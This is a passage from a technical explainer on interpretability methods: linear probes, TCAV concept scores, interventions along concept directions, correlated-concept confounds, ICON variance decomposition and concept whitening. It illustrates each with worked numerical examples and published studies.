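The network computes the embedding from the input, so the embedding can't contain information about the concept that the input lacks. The network can only make that information easier to read, or lose it. Training a linear classifier on the raw inputs shows how easy the concept was to read beforehand, and training one on the embeddings of an untrained network shows how much the architecture contributes without training. That contribution can be large. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) reports that the first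 layers of a network for handwritten digits were useful to linear classifiers before any training.

In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) ran both controls on SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules from purchasable ingredients and known chemical reactions. Its training rewarded molecules that scored well on a standard measure of drug-likeness. Linear probes on its embeddings of 32,054 molecules recovered 11 properties, some almost perfectly. With shuffled labels, the probes did no better than chance, so they weren't memorizing.

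For drug-likeness, the probe on the network's embeddings explained 59% of the variation between molecules. A probe on simple chemical descriptors, without the network, explained 61%. A harder test used only molecules whose core structures didn't appear in the probe's training examples. The descriptor probe fell to 57%, while the embedding probe stayed at 59%. This evidence alone might suggest that the network had learned something more general about chemistry.

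Results from the untrained network rule out most of that interpretation. The probe explained 58.1% of the variation in drug-likeness when the network had random weights, and 58.6% after training. On the researchers' accuracy measures, training raised the probes' scores by no more than 0.036 for any of the 11 properties. The researchers tried only one set of random weights and didn't repeat this control on the harder test, but gaps this small leave little for training to explain. Training clearly changed the network, because the trained version designs good molecules and the untrained one can't, but these probes don't detect that change.

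For text, the raw-input control can be very crude. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares probes on a language model with a classifier that only counts fragments of three to five characters in the prompt. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires the strongest classifier one can build from the surface differences between the two sets of texts. This is a better standard, because a weak baseline makes any embedding look good.

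With tabular data, the concept is often one of the input columns, such as "has cancer". A classifier given the raw inputs will then identify it perfectly, so this control can't show that training made the concept easier to read. It is more useful to compare what the trained and untrained networks retain, especially when they compress 14 features into ten numbers or fewer.

Training itself can have several stages. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained some of them only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Others trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. A probe then tried to tell past from present tense in new sentences, with these results for one of the architectures:

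| Starting word embeddings | Mixed tenses in training | Past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| pretrained on other text | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| random | 63.8% | 63.1% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The probe's accuracy was almost the same whether or not tense could help with the task, but starting from pretrained word embeddings raised it by nearly 20 percentage points. An analyst who probed only the finished network could easily have concluded that it had learned tense in order to compare sentences.

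### The directional derivative and the TCAV score

Testing for use requires an intervention, and the TCAV score is based on the smallest possible one. Let g_k(u) be the output for class *k*, computed from the embedding *u*, and let *v* be a concept direction of length one. A step of size ε along *v* changes each number uᵢ by εvᵢ, which changes the output by about εvᵢ times the slope ∂g_k/∂uᵢ. Adding these contributions, dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives the *directional derivative*:

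S(u) = v₁ ∂g_k/∂u₁ + … + v_d ∂g_k/∂u_d = v · ∇g_k(u)

Kim and colleagues compute it for every available input of the class and count the positive values:

TCAV score = (inputs of class *k* with S > 0) / (all inputs of class *k*)

A direction can separate the examples perfectly even if moving along it has no effect on the network's output. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and the output is u₁ − u₂. The gradient of the output with respect to these numbers is then (1, −1) everywhere.

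| Photograph | Embedding | Score along (1, 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| striped | (3, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| striped | (2, 3) | 5 | −1 |
| striped | (3, 3) | 6 | 0 |
| other | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| other | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| other | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The mean difference and the support vector machine both give the direction (1, 1), and every striped photograph scores far above every unstriped one. The network therefore encodes stripes, but this output does not use them. The output subtracts the second number from the first, and moving a photograph along (1, 1) raises both numbers equally, so the output does not change (1 × 1 + 1 × −1 = 0).

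The TCAV score is misleading in this case. No derivative is positive, so the score is 0, which normally means that the concept always counts against the class. In practice, the estimated direction would also be slightly off. A direction of (1.01, 1) would make every derivative slightly positive and the score 1, while (0.99, 1) would return the score to 0. Nicolson and colleagues point out that any single direction gets a score of exactly 0 or 1 when no non-linear step follows the layer, because the gradient is then the same for every input, and they leave such layers out.

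The score can mislead because it counts the signs of the derivatives and ignores their sizes. A concept that raises the output by 0.001 for every zebra gets a score of 1. One that raises it by 5 for 45% of zebras and lowers it by 0.01 for the rest gets 0.45, just below the neutral value of 0.5. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes instead. Reporting the average derivative and its spread next to the score takes almost no extra computation, since the analyst has already computed every derivative.

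### A test with captioned photographs

Kim and colleagues tested the TCAV score on networks for which they knew roughly what each one relied on. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on versions with different amounts of noise in the captions. With no noise, every cab photograph had the word "cab" at the bottom. At 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word.

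A network could learn to use the object, the caption or both. To find out which it used, the researchers tested it on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been using the object. They then estimated one direction for the object and one for the caption, using pictures in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

For cabs, all four networks relied mostly on the object, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the object as the captions became noisier, and the object's TCAV score rose too. Fifty people tried to judge which concept was more important using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. They were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

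This is decent evidence that the score can track a large difference in how much a network relies on a concept. But the test only compared trends for two classes in four networks, and an object and a printed word are very easy to tell apart. It doesn't show that the score would work for a subtler concept, such as "irregular streaks" in a skin photograph.

Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease. For the mild grade, it had a fairly high TCAV score for a type of aneurysm more typical of the next grade up. The network also often graded mild cases one level too high, which is consistent with it giving these aneurysms too much weight. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the network to give them less weight. Nobody edited the aneurysms out of the pictures to see whether the grade changed, so this explanation of the errors is plausible but unconfirmed.

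### Significance and repeated random sets

Since any set of pictures yields a direction, Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They keep the concept examples but draw a new random comparison set, re-estimate the direction and recompute the TCAV score, typically 500 times. A t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a correction for testing multiple hypotheses. The test removed some implausible results, such as a high score for "dotted" in one layer's explanation of zebras.

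As with the chi-squared test, a small p-value doesn't imply a large effect. For example, 500 scores that average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2 give a p-value below 0.001. Because every run uses the same positive examples, accidental features of those examples can also make a meaningless concept look significant.

Pfau and colleagues measured how often this happens. They chose pairs of concepts and classes that seemed unrelated, such as textures for great white sharks and colours for aprons, and tested five layers of an image network. The t-test found a significant effect every time. They recommend comparing the score with those from shuffled labels instead (a permutation test), since each shuffle has its own accidental features. They also tried replacing the derivative with a larger step along the direction. For textures and sharks, the shares of significant results before correcting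 for multiple tests were:

| Measure of sensitivity | t-test | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|
| derivative | 100% | 60% |
| larger step | 93% | 13% |

After the correction, combining larger steps with permutation gave no false positives for either pair. Some of the original hits may have been real, because nobody knows for certain that the network ignores texture when it recognizes sharks. But a test that comes out positive for everything provides no information about which hits are real.

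Nicolson and colleagues use a variant that compares the concept's scores with those of directions between random sets, rather than with 0.5. This corrects the baseline when random directions don't average 0.5, but it doesn't solve the problem of shared positive examples.

### Different layers, different answers

An analyst usually wants to know whether the network uses stripes, while a TCAV score concerns one direction in one layer. Nicolson and colleagues worked out when directions in two layers can be equivalent. Let *h* be the function that turns the earlier layer's embedding *a* into the later one's. A step v₁ in the earlier layer has the same effect as a step v₂ in the later layer if, for every input,

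h(a + v₁) = h(a) + v₂.

The difference h(a + v₁) − h(a) must therefore be constant. Its derivative with respect to *a* is then zero, so the slope of *h* repeats with period v₁. Integrating the slope shows that *h* must be the sum of a function with period v₁ and a nonzero linear function.

A purely linear *h* satisfies this. But most networks also use a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 before a ReLU raises its output by 1 if the input was 2, by 0.5 if it was −0.5, and by 0 if it was −5, so no single v₂ matches all three. Nicolson and colleagues think a real network is unlikely to have exactly the right repeating form.

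Two directions that fail this strict condition could still have TCAV scores on the same side of neutral, so the researchers also measured the size of the mismatch. Even when they optimized v₂ to imitate a "striped" direction from an earlier layer, some error remained. Ordinary "striped" directions from the two layers matched less closely than the optimized pair but more closely than random directions, so they are related but not interchangeable.

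The TCAV scores for a concept sometimes conflicted between layers. In a network trained on Elements, the researchers' collection of artificial shapes, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the classifiers for crosses were over 93% accurate in both. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, the output for "tiger" was sensitive to stripes in a late layer but apparently not in earlier ones. In the melanoma network, rulers seemed to count towards melanoma in one layer and against it in another. The ruler classifiers in those two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so accuracy gave no reason to trust one layer over the other.

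To measure how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues computed

consistency = |2(q − 0.5)|,

where *q* is the share of layers in which the concept's TCAV score lies above the average for random directions. The result is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. A value of 0.5 or less means that at least a quarter of the layers disagree with the others. This happened for 23% of the 690 concept–class pairs in Elements and 14% of the 96 pairs in the ResNet-50. Most pairs were consistent, with averages of 0.84 and 0.87, but an analyst who tests only one layer can't tell which kind of pair they have.

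The researchers suspect that different layers represent different parts of a concept. When they generated images to match the "car" directions, those for earlier layers contained boxy shapes and those for later layers contained recognizable sections of cars. They recommend testing several layers. If the layers disagree, it is sensible to treat the sign of the effect as unknown, because picking the layer with the most intuitive result would defeat the purpose of testing several.

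The strength of a score isn't comparable across layers either. Pfau and colleagues found that their version of the score became more extreme closer to the output, which they attribute to the rest of the network being more nearly linear. In a linear network, every input responds in the same direction, however weakly. This may also explain some of the rise towards the final layer that Kim and colleagues report in a race concept's score for "ping-pong ball".

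### Adding and removing a direction

Larger interventions can reveal effects that a derivative misses. *Adding* a direction replaces *u* with u + αv for some step size α. *Removing* it replaces *u* with u − (v · u)v, which sets the component along *v* to zero. Suppose a zebra photograph has a stripe value *s* of 3, and a second feature *t*, for black-and-white colouring, of 2.9. The interventions give different answers for three simple outputs:

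| Output | Derivative along *s* | Change after adding 1 to *s* | Change after setting *s* to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the smaller of *s* and 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| the larger of *s* and *t* | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 0.01 × *s* | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |

If an output depends entirely on stripes but has leveled off at 1, only removing the stripes reveals that dependence. If the output is the larger of stripes and another feature, removing stripes has little effect because the other feature then determines the output, so stripes look almost irrelevant. An output of 0.01 × *s*, where *s* is the strength of the stripes, would give a TCAV score of 1 even though the effect is trivial.

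The size of the step also matters, because a large step can produce an embedding that no real input would have, and the network's response to it is then little guide to its normal behaviour. Nicolson and colleagues typically use steps of 1% of the average embedding length. When removing a concept, it is safer to set the component to its average over ordinary inputs than to zero, unless zero is a typical value.

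Pfau and colleagues tested interventions on the embedding by comparing them with edits to the images. They trained a network to detect cancer in images of lymph nodes, after raising the contrast of the cancerous ones so that contrast became a misleading cue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3%, an almost invisible amount, and recorded how much the prediction changed. Adding a contrast direction to the embedding correctly identified the more sensitive image in 92% of pairs. Using the derivative did so in 45%, slightly worse than guessing.

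They blame the derivative's linear approximation, but their other results make that doubtful. A step a hundredth as long still ordered 81% of pairs correctly, and the average change in the output grew in proportion to the step over that range, as it would if the linear approximation held. A more likely reason is that their derivative score was a cosine similarity with the gradient, which ignores the gradient's length and therefore much of the difference in sensitivity between images. The derivative score also did better in the other layers they tested, at 68–70%.

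Adding a direction worked less well for textures on pictures of clothing, where it ordered 64% of pairs correctly. When the researchers edited contrast, a single direction accounted for up to 84% of the change in embeddings by their measure, but when they edited textures, it accounted for at most 44%. Adding the same direction to every embedding can't reproduce a change well if that change differs from picture to picture.

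The best-known removal method is *amnesic probing*, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021 for language models. It trains a linear classifier for a property, projects out the classifier's direction, trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats until no classifier can predict the property. Researchers then measure how much the model's behaviour changes. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions, since deleting enough of an embedding would damage any model. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports that Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much the property mattered to the task.

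Other evidence is more favourable to probes. *Probing Classifiers* cites a study in which models tended to rely more on properties that were easier to extract. Ease of extraction is a stricter measure than accuracy because it accounts for how complex the probe must be, so it may help researchers choose which concepts to test by intervention.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* argues that if a network keeps its accuracy after losing a property, it didn't need the property, but that a loss of accuracy doesn't prove the property was important. The removal may have damaged something else, such as a correlated concept that lies partly along the same direction. Unchanged accuracy shows that the property wasn't needed only if the removal was complete, and the paper's own attempts to suppress properties left some information behind. Even after a complete removal, the network may have used the property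 without needing it, as in the example of the zebra with two features.

To show that a network uses a concept, an intervention must also measure the effect on the network's own output. A S and colleagues switched off individual features extracted from SynFlowNet's embeddings and checked the effect on their probes. In the clearest cases, predictions of the targeted property worsened 8 to 23 times as much as predictions of the others. This shows that the features carry specific chemical information but, as the researchers acknowledge, not that the network uses them to design molecules, because they didn't rerun the design process after switching the features off.

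Where an analyst can edit the input, as with contrast or captions, that is the most convincing test of whether the output depends on a concept. It doesn't show that the effect passes through a particular direction. To test that, the analyst can embed both the original and the edited picture, then transfer only the difference along *v*:

u_new = u_original + (v · (u_edited − u_original))v

If *v* carries the effect, the output should change about as much as it did for the edited picture. If it barely changes, the concept probably reaches the output by another route. This method gives the step a realistic size for each input, although the new embedding may still be an unusual combination of values.

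### Trends in a plot without an effect

Projection plots involve no intervention, so even a strong trend in the predictions can be misleading. Take the output u₁ − u₂ again, and suppose that across all inputs the two numbers are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. The score u₁ + u₂ and the output then have a covariance of 4 − 1 = 3 and a variance of 5 each, so their correlation is 3/5 = 0.6. A plot of the average output in each bin would rise clearly from left to right, because inputs with high scores tend to have a high u₁ and the output depends on u₁. Yet a step along (1, 1) doesn't change the output.

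The same could happen in Chen's plots of predicted survival, and Chen's disclaimer of causal claims applies to them. Each plot covers a single embedding space, so the method isn't designed to explain how the whole model makes its predictions. Chen suggests using it to check whether a model's associations agree with the clinical literature, or to find new associations worth investigating.

For the hospital network, a basic test of use would be easy to add. Because its risk score is w · u + b, a step along an anchor direction *v* of length one changes the risk at the rate w · v. In the version that keeps every embedding at length one, the analyst has to rescale the embedding after the step, and the rate becomes

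w · v − (u · v)(w · u),

which differs from patient to patient. Plotting this rate against the projection score, next to the predicted survival curves, would show whether the trend along the direction comes with an effect.

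## Correlated concepts

Some concepts tend to occur together. Older patients, for example, are more likely to be retired. A score for one such concept can partly measure the other. What an analyst can do about this depends on where the concepts are correlated:

- **In the examples.** The positive set shows more of the second concept than the comparison set does, so the estimated direction includes it.
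- **In the training data.** The network saw the two concepts together so often that it had little reason to represent them separately.
- **In the audited data.** The inputs that the analyst scores tend to show both concepts or neither. Scores for one then rise with the other even if the network and the direction keep them apart.

Better examples can correct a biased direction, but they can't separate concepts that the network itself has merged.

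### A confounder in the examples

Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to an embedding, and a *confounder*, something that tends to accompany the concept, adds (0, 1). The confounder appears in 90% of the positive examples and 10% of the comparison examples. The two sets then have means of (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.1), so the mean-difference direction is (1, 0.8).

| Input | Embedding | Score along (1, 0.8) | Score along (1, 0) |
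|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| confounder only | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 |
| concept only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| both | (1, 1) | 1.8 | 1 |

An input with only the confounder scores almost as high as one with only the concept, so a little noise can reverse their order. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.5 in both numbers, the biased direction ranks the concept-only input higher 59% of the time, compared with 92% for the correct direction, (1, 0).

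Testing on held-out inputs from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because the confounder helps predict the label there. Given a random positive and a random comparison input from that collection, the biased direction ranks the positive higher 95% of the time, compared with 92% for the correct direction.

A classifier direction includes less of the confounder, and how much less depends on the noise. With the noise above, linear discriminant analysis gives (1, 0.59). With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, it gives (1, 0.08), because the concept alone then separates the sets almost perfectly and the confounder adds little.

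Matching the examples solves the problem because a feature that is equally common in both sets drops out of the mean difference. The direction is then (1, 0), however common the confounder is. Partial matching also helps. With shares of 60% and 40%, the direction is (1, 0.2).

If collecting new examples isn't possible, the analyst can give more weight to the positive examples that lack the confounder. Suppose ten out of 100 lack it. Counting each of those ten nine times brings the confounder's share down to 50%, but the average then depends heavily on ten inputs. The usual formula for effective sample size gives (90 + 10·9)² / (90 + 10·81) = 36, so the weighted average is about as reliable as an unweighted average of 36 examples.

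Matching also requires the analyst to know what the confounder is and which examples show it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods for stopping image networks from relying on misleading cues, and many of these methods need the same information. They conclude that labelling by hand is often infeasible, and that an automated alternative struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. The validation data also contained too few of the rare combinations to tune the methods reliably. When the analyst can paste the confounder into a picture, as with a timestamp, they can avoid this shortage by editing each picture to create a perfectly matched partner.

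### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues tested the effect of correlated training data by training networks on three versions of Elements, their dataset of artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. The versions differed only in how often red and triangles appeared together. The researchers then estimated several directions for each concept and averaged the cosine similarities between them.

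| Training images | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" directions |
|---|---|
| all combinations of colour, shape and texture equally likely | no positive similarity |
| triangles are the only red shapes | slightly positive |
| red and triangle always occur together | close to that between two "red" directions |

In the last version, nothing in the training data distinguishes red from triangular, so the network can fit the data without representing them separately. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the convergence happened inside the network. The comparison images resembled the training images, so the concept examples probably contained the same association. Using one balanced set of examples, including red squares, for all three networks would separate the effect of the network from the effect of the examples.

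The association also affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" did too. A small admixture is enough to cause this. Suppose the estimated "red" direction is really W_red + c·W_triangle, and the network ignores red for this class. The slope of the output along the direction is then

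0 + c × (slope along W_triangle),

which is positive wherever triangles help. The TCAV score counts only signs, so it would be 1 however small *c* is.

Nicolson and colleagues think the second network probably didn't use red, since it recognized all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. That result shows the network didn't need red, but it could still have used red as extra evidence, because every red shape in its training data was a triangle. Testing it on images of striped red squares, which that version of the dataset excludes, would show whether it did.

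Under one definition, a direction for one concept is *entangled* with a second concept if every example of the second scores higher along it than every example without the second. This definition is too strict to catch some serious cases. In the worked example, an input with only the confounder scores 0.8 along the biased direction and an input with only the concept scores 1, so the direction doesn't count as entangled if the examples without the confounder include concept-only inputs. The average gap between the scores of examples with and without the second concept is a more useful measure.

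They also found that directions for mutually exclusive concepts, such as red and blue, often had negative cosine similarities. They take this to mean that the network has learned that a shape can't be both. The choice of comparison set could produce the same result. Suppose each image shows one shape, equally often red, blue or green, and the layer stores each colour in its own number. Comparing each colour with the other two gives the direction (1, −0.5, −0.5) for red and (−0.5, 1, −0.5) for blue. Their cosine similarity is −0.5, even though the layer keeps the colours separate.

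Concept directions estimated from real photographs show the same groupings. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated directions for 40 labelled attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The directions for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" were very similar, and those for "mustache" and "makeup" were roughly opposite. These groupings largely match how often the attributes occur together in the photographs. As with Elements, the network was trained on the same dataset that supplied the concept examples, so the similarities could come from either the training or the examples.

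### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Correlation in the audited data can mislead even when the network represents two concepts separately. Suppose a network that processes brain scans relies on a person's sex, and the men in the audited sample have higher incomes than the women. A probe can then predict income from the embeddings with some success, even if they encode nothing else about income.

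Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, blame the practice of scoring concepts one at a time. Separate scores count shared information repeatedly, and they can't show whether the list of concepts is missing something important. Their alternative, ICON (short for Independent Canonical Concepts), divides the variance of a whole layer among all the concepts at once:

1. Collect embeddings of held-out inputs, with labels for every concept and for the outcome that the network predicts. Standardize all the columns.
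2. Find a weighted mix of the concepts and outcome, and a direction in the embedding, whose scores have the largest possible covariance. This technique is called partial least squares. Subtract what the pair accounts for and repeat, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance between concepts and embeddings.
3. Calculate the share of the layer's variance that the concepts explain through each pair.
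4. Divide that share among the original concepts. Start with the one that has the largest weight in the mix and add the others to a regression one by one. Each gets only the variance that the earlier ones left unexplained.

For step 3, write hᵢ for the embeddings' scores along the *i*-th direction, and γᵢ for the vector of slopes that shows how much each number in the embedding changes with hᵢ. If the concepts and outcome together explain a share Rᵢ² of the variance of hᵢ, the pair's share of the layer is

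‖γᵢ‖² · Var(hᵢ) · Rᵢ² / (total variance of the layer).

The shares of all the concepts, the outcome and the unexplained remainder add up to 1.

To see how the division works, suppose a layer has a single number, which is exactly the person's sex, and that sex and income have a correlation of 0.5. Taken alone, income explains 0.5², or 25%, of the variance. In ICON, the weights in the mix are proportional to the covariances, here 1 for sex and 0.5 for income. Sex has the larger weight, so it goes first and explains all the variance, leaving none for income.

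The same rule works badly when two correlated concepts both matter. Suppose the number is 0.6a + 0.5b, where *a* and *b* are standardized concepts with a correlation of 0.8. Their covariances with the number are 1.00 and 0.98, so the rule takes *a* first and assigns it 92% of the variance, leaving 8% for *b*. If sampling noise reversed the order, *b* would get 88% and *a* 12%. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't determine how to divide shared variance. They chose this rule because it reduces false positives, which suits a screening tool. However, a low share doesn't show that the network ignores a concept.

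### A simulation with 90 networks

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images whose causes they controlled. Sixteen attributes, such as the positions and colours of shapes, determined each image. Of 100 concepts, 15 influenced the image, and two of these also influenced the outcome. The other 85 had no effect on the image, but 60 of them were correlated with a concept that did.

They trained 90 networks, using six versions of the causal relationships, five network sizes and three random seeds. They defined a concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that changed when they varied that concept in the simulation. They gave each method 500 test images and 30 concepts, and rescaled its scores to add up to 1. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

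| Layer | ICON's error | Lowest error among seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| one before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

In the last internal layer, the best alternative to ICON was partial R², which measures how much explained variance a regression loses when one concept is left out. Partial R² needed about 5,000 images to match ICON's accuracy there, whereas ICON's error levelled off at about 250. Partial R² was slightly better than ICON at the output, where ordinary regression is reliable because the layer contains a single number.

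The methods differed most in how much importance they gave irrelevant concepts. As the correlation between these concepts and the real causes rose from 0 to 0.6, that importance grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes and at most 1.2 with ICON.

The design favours ICON by leaving out the case where its rule is weakest, when two correlated concepts both matter. The concepts that influenced the images were independent of one another. Rane and colleagues note that the errors for probes and CAVs are hard to interpret because those methods don't try to estimate shares of variance. The comparison with partial R² is fairer, and ICON's lead there is still large.

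### An artifact the network had never seen

The next test used the ISIC 2019 skin photographs and the image network VGG16. Rane and colleagues removed all photographs with a visible microscope lens, then pasted an artificial lens into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images and trained a network on each version. The more often the lens appeared with melanoma, the more a network's accuracy depended on it. ICON's score for the lens at the output also rose, from about 0% to 43% of the total for the 18 concepts and diagnoses on the list.

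They then audited the clean network, which had never seen a lens, on test images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, the methods gave these results:

- **Linear probes** gave the lens up to 12% of the total importance, and the figure rose with the correlation. An equal division among the 18 items would be 5.6%.
- **TCAV scores** for the lens stayed high and changed erratically, with both classifier and mean-difference directions.
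- **ICON** gave it less than 1% in all nine test sets.

A second artifact gave similar results. The researchers added timestamps to images that contained a lens and audited a network that had learned to use the lens but had never seen a timestamp. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%. TCAV gave it about 9% when using the mean difference, while its scores with a classifier direction ranged from 0.5% to 11% across test sets.

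This is strong evidence that probe scores can reflect the audited data instead of the network's training. It is weaker evidence that the correct score was zero, because pasting an unfamiliar lens over a photograph may still change the network's output, even though the network can't have learned to associate that lens with melanoma. Rane and colleagues could have measured this effect by running the clean network on each photograph with and without the lens.

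The percentages also don't show how much of the variance ICON left unexplained. The concepts and diagnoses left about 80% or more unexplained in every hidden layer, both in the clean network and in one trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images. At the output, about 55% was unexplained in the clean network and 42% in the other.

### Brain scans and the limits of ICON

Rane and colleagues also audited two networks that read brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. One distinguished binge drinkers from people who never binge, with 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, and drinking itself explained almost nothing beyond that. The probes also pointed to drinking and several health measures. When they retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.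 This supports ICON's result. Retraining on an uncorrelated sample is a useful check for any suspected shortcut when it is practical.

The other network estimated people's ages with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in its output to actual age, under 1% to other concepts such as the date of the scan, and left 22% unexplained. Probes ranked employment status and sex highest after age. The researchers then built test sets in which a concept was no longer correlated with age. For the six concepts they could test this way, including sex, the network's error hardly changed.

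They couldn't build such a set for employment status, the probes' top result, because the youngest group contained no retired people. A second test checked whether the network's output still depended on each concept after accounting for age and the other concepts. It showed no significant dependence on employment status, but a small but significant dependence on each of the three concepts that ICON ranked highest after age.

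ICON can only account for the concepts on the list it is given. A large unexplained share could mean either that a concept is missing from the list or that the layer represents a listed concept non-linearly. A small unexplained share doesn't rule out a missing concept, because the outcome is on the list and ICON can assign it the share of any unlisted shortcut correlated with it. If nobody had recorded sex in the drinking study, ICON would have attributed some of its effect to drinking.

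ICON also requires every audited input to be labeled for every concept, while a CAV requires only a separate set of examples for each concept. ICON describes associations, so Rane and colleagues recommend following it with targeted tests. A share of variance doesn't rank individual inputs, so ICON is best used to check a projection plot.

### Ways to separate concepts

ICON divides up correlated information but leaves the network and its concept directions unchanged. Other methods intervene at various stages to try to obtain directions that each represent one concept.

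| Method | What it changes | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| matched examples | the concept examples | the analyst knows the confounder and can find every combination | extra labels, fewer usable examples |
| orthogonal directions | the estimated directions | different concepts have perpendicular directions | some directions may become less accurate |
| concept whitening | one layer of the network | the concepts' scores should be uncorrelated | further training, examples of each concept |
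| Sparse Concept Anchoring | the training of the network | the analyst can choose the concepts in advance | a new network, with carefully tuned training |

### Orthogonal directions

Erogullari and colleagues estimate all the directions together and penalize those that aren't perpendicular. If the rows of a matrix *C* are the concept directions and *I* is the identity matrix, they minimize

(error of the mean-difference fit) + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

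The second term is zero when every direction has length one and is perpendicular to all the others, and α sets the term's weight. The method doesn't require retraining the network, but it needs many more dimensions than concepts so that all the directions can be perpendicular.

In the worked example, suppose the two sets are the same size and the analyst also estimates the confounder's direction from them. The two estimated directions are (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. A penalty that treats both equally moves them to the correct directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). But (1, 0.8) and (−0.8, 1) are also perpendicular, and both are wrong, so a perpendicular pair isn't necessarily accurate. The method also can't recover directions that really overlap, like those for "boat" and "sky" in the earlier example, because any perpendicular pair misrepresents at least one of them.

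On CelebA, the directions became almost perfectly perpendicular. On average, they separated images with and without each attribute nearly as well as before, though the direction for "young" got noticeably worse and the one for "pale skin" improved. With a very large α, the penalty outweighed the data and the directions became useless.

Erogullari and colleagues use separation to check that the directions still represent their concepts, but this check is unreliable when the test images contain the same correlations. In the worked example, replacing the biased direction with the correct one lowers separation from 95% to 92%, so a small drop could mean that the correction worked.

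Their interventions are better evidence. Moving a portrait along the original "necktie" direction in an image generator also added moustaches and glasses, while moving it along the perpendicular direction added a necktie with fewer side effects. This result comes from only a few example pictures, but a second experiment measured the effect. The researchers put a timestamp on 40% of blond portraits and 0.5% of the others, and a white box on 50% of the images with timestamps and 10% of those without. They then trained a network to recognize blond hair, and it learned to rely on the timestamp.

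Removing the original timestamp direction helped slightly on images with timestamps but clearly lowered accuracy on clean ones. Removing the perpendicular direction worked well on both. The assumption is reasonable here because a timestamp and a white box are unrelated objects, but it is harder to defend for beards and moustaches.

### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) change the network instead in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (this is not the Chen behind the anchor-direction plots). They argue that ordinary training doesn't make a layer separate concepts, so directions estimated afterwards may not represent them cleanly. Their method replaces one normalization layer with two operations.

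The first operation is *whitening*, which subtracts the mean embedding and multiplies by a matrix *W* chosen so that WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of all the embeddings. Afterwards, every number in the embedding has variance 1 and no two are correlated. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) points out that standardizing would leave the correlations in place. The second operation rotates the whitened space, which doesn't bring the correlations back. The rotation is chosen so that the examples of each concept score as high as possible, on average, along that concept's own axis.

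Training alternates between the network's normal task and this alignment. For networks already trained to recognize scenes, one more pass through the data was enough to keep accuracy within one percentage point of the original. The average cosine similarity between images of different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05.

That drop exaggerates the improvement, because images of the same concept also became less similar. The ratio of similarity between concepts to similarity within them still fell substantially, from 0.94 to 0.35, but this implies that two images of the same concept now have an average cosine of only about 0.14.

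Whitening can also overcorrect. In the worked example, with the same noise and an axis for each concept, applying both operations to the embeddings gives the main concept a scoring direction of about (1, −0.21). An input with only the confounder then scores lower than an input with neither concept. The method makes the two axes uncorrelated across the data, but the concepts are correlated, so at least one axis has to misrepresent its concept.

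Uncorrelated axes can still share information. If a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found this kind of leakage in a network with concept whitening. The axes for two concepts separated their examples well, but a more flexible model could predict any of three concepts from any single axis with over 95% accuracy.

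An axis can also represent something simpler than its label. When Chen and colleagues whitened an early layer, the images that ranked highest on the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. They see this as a way to discover what the early layer uses in place of the full concept. That is reasonable as long as the analyst relies on the images rather than the label.

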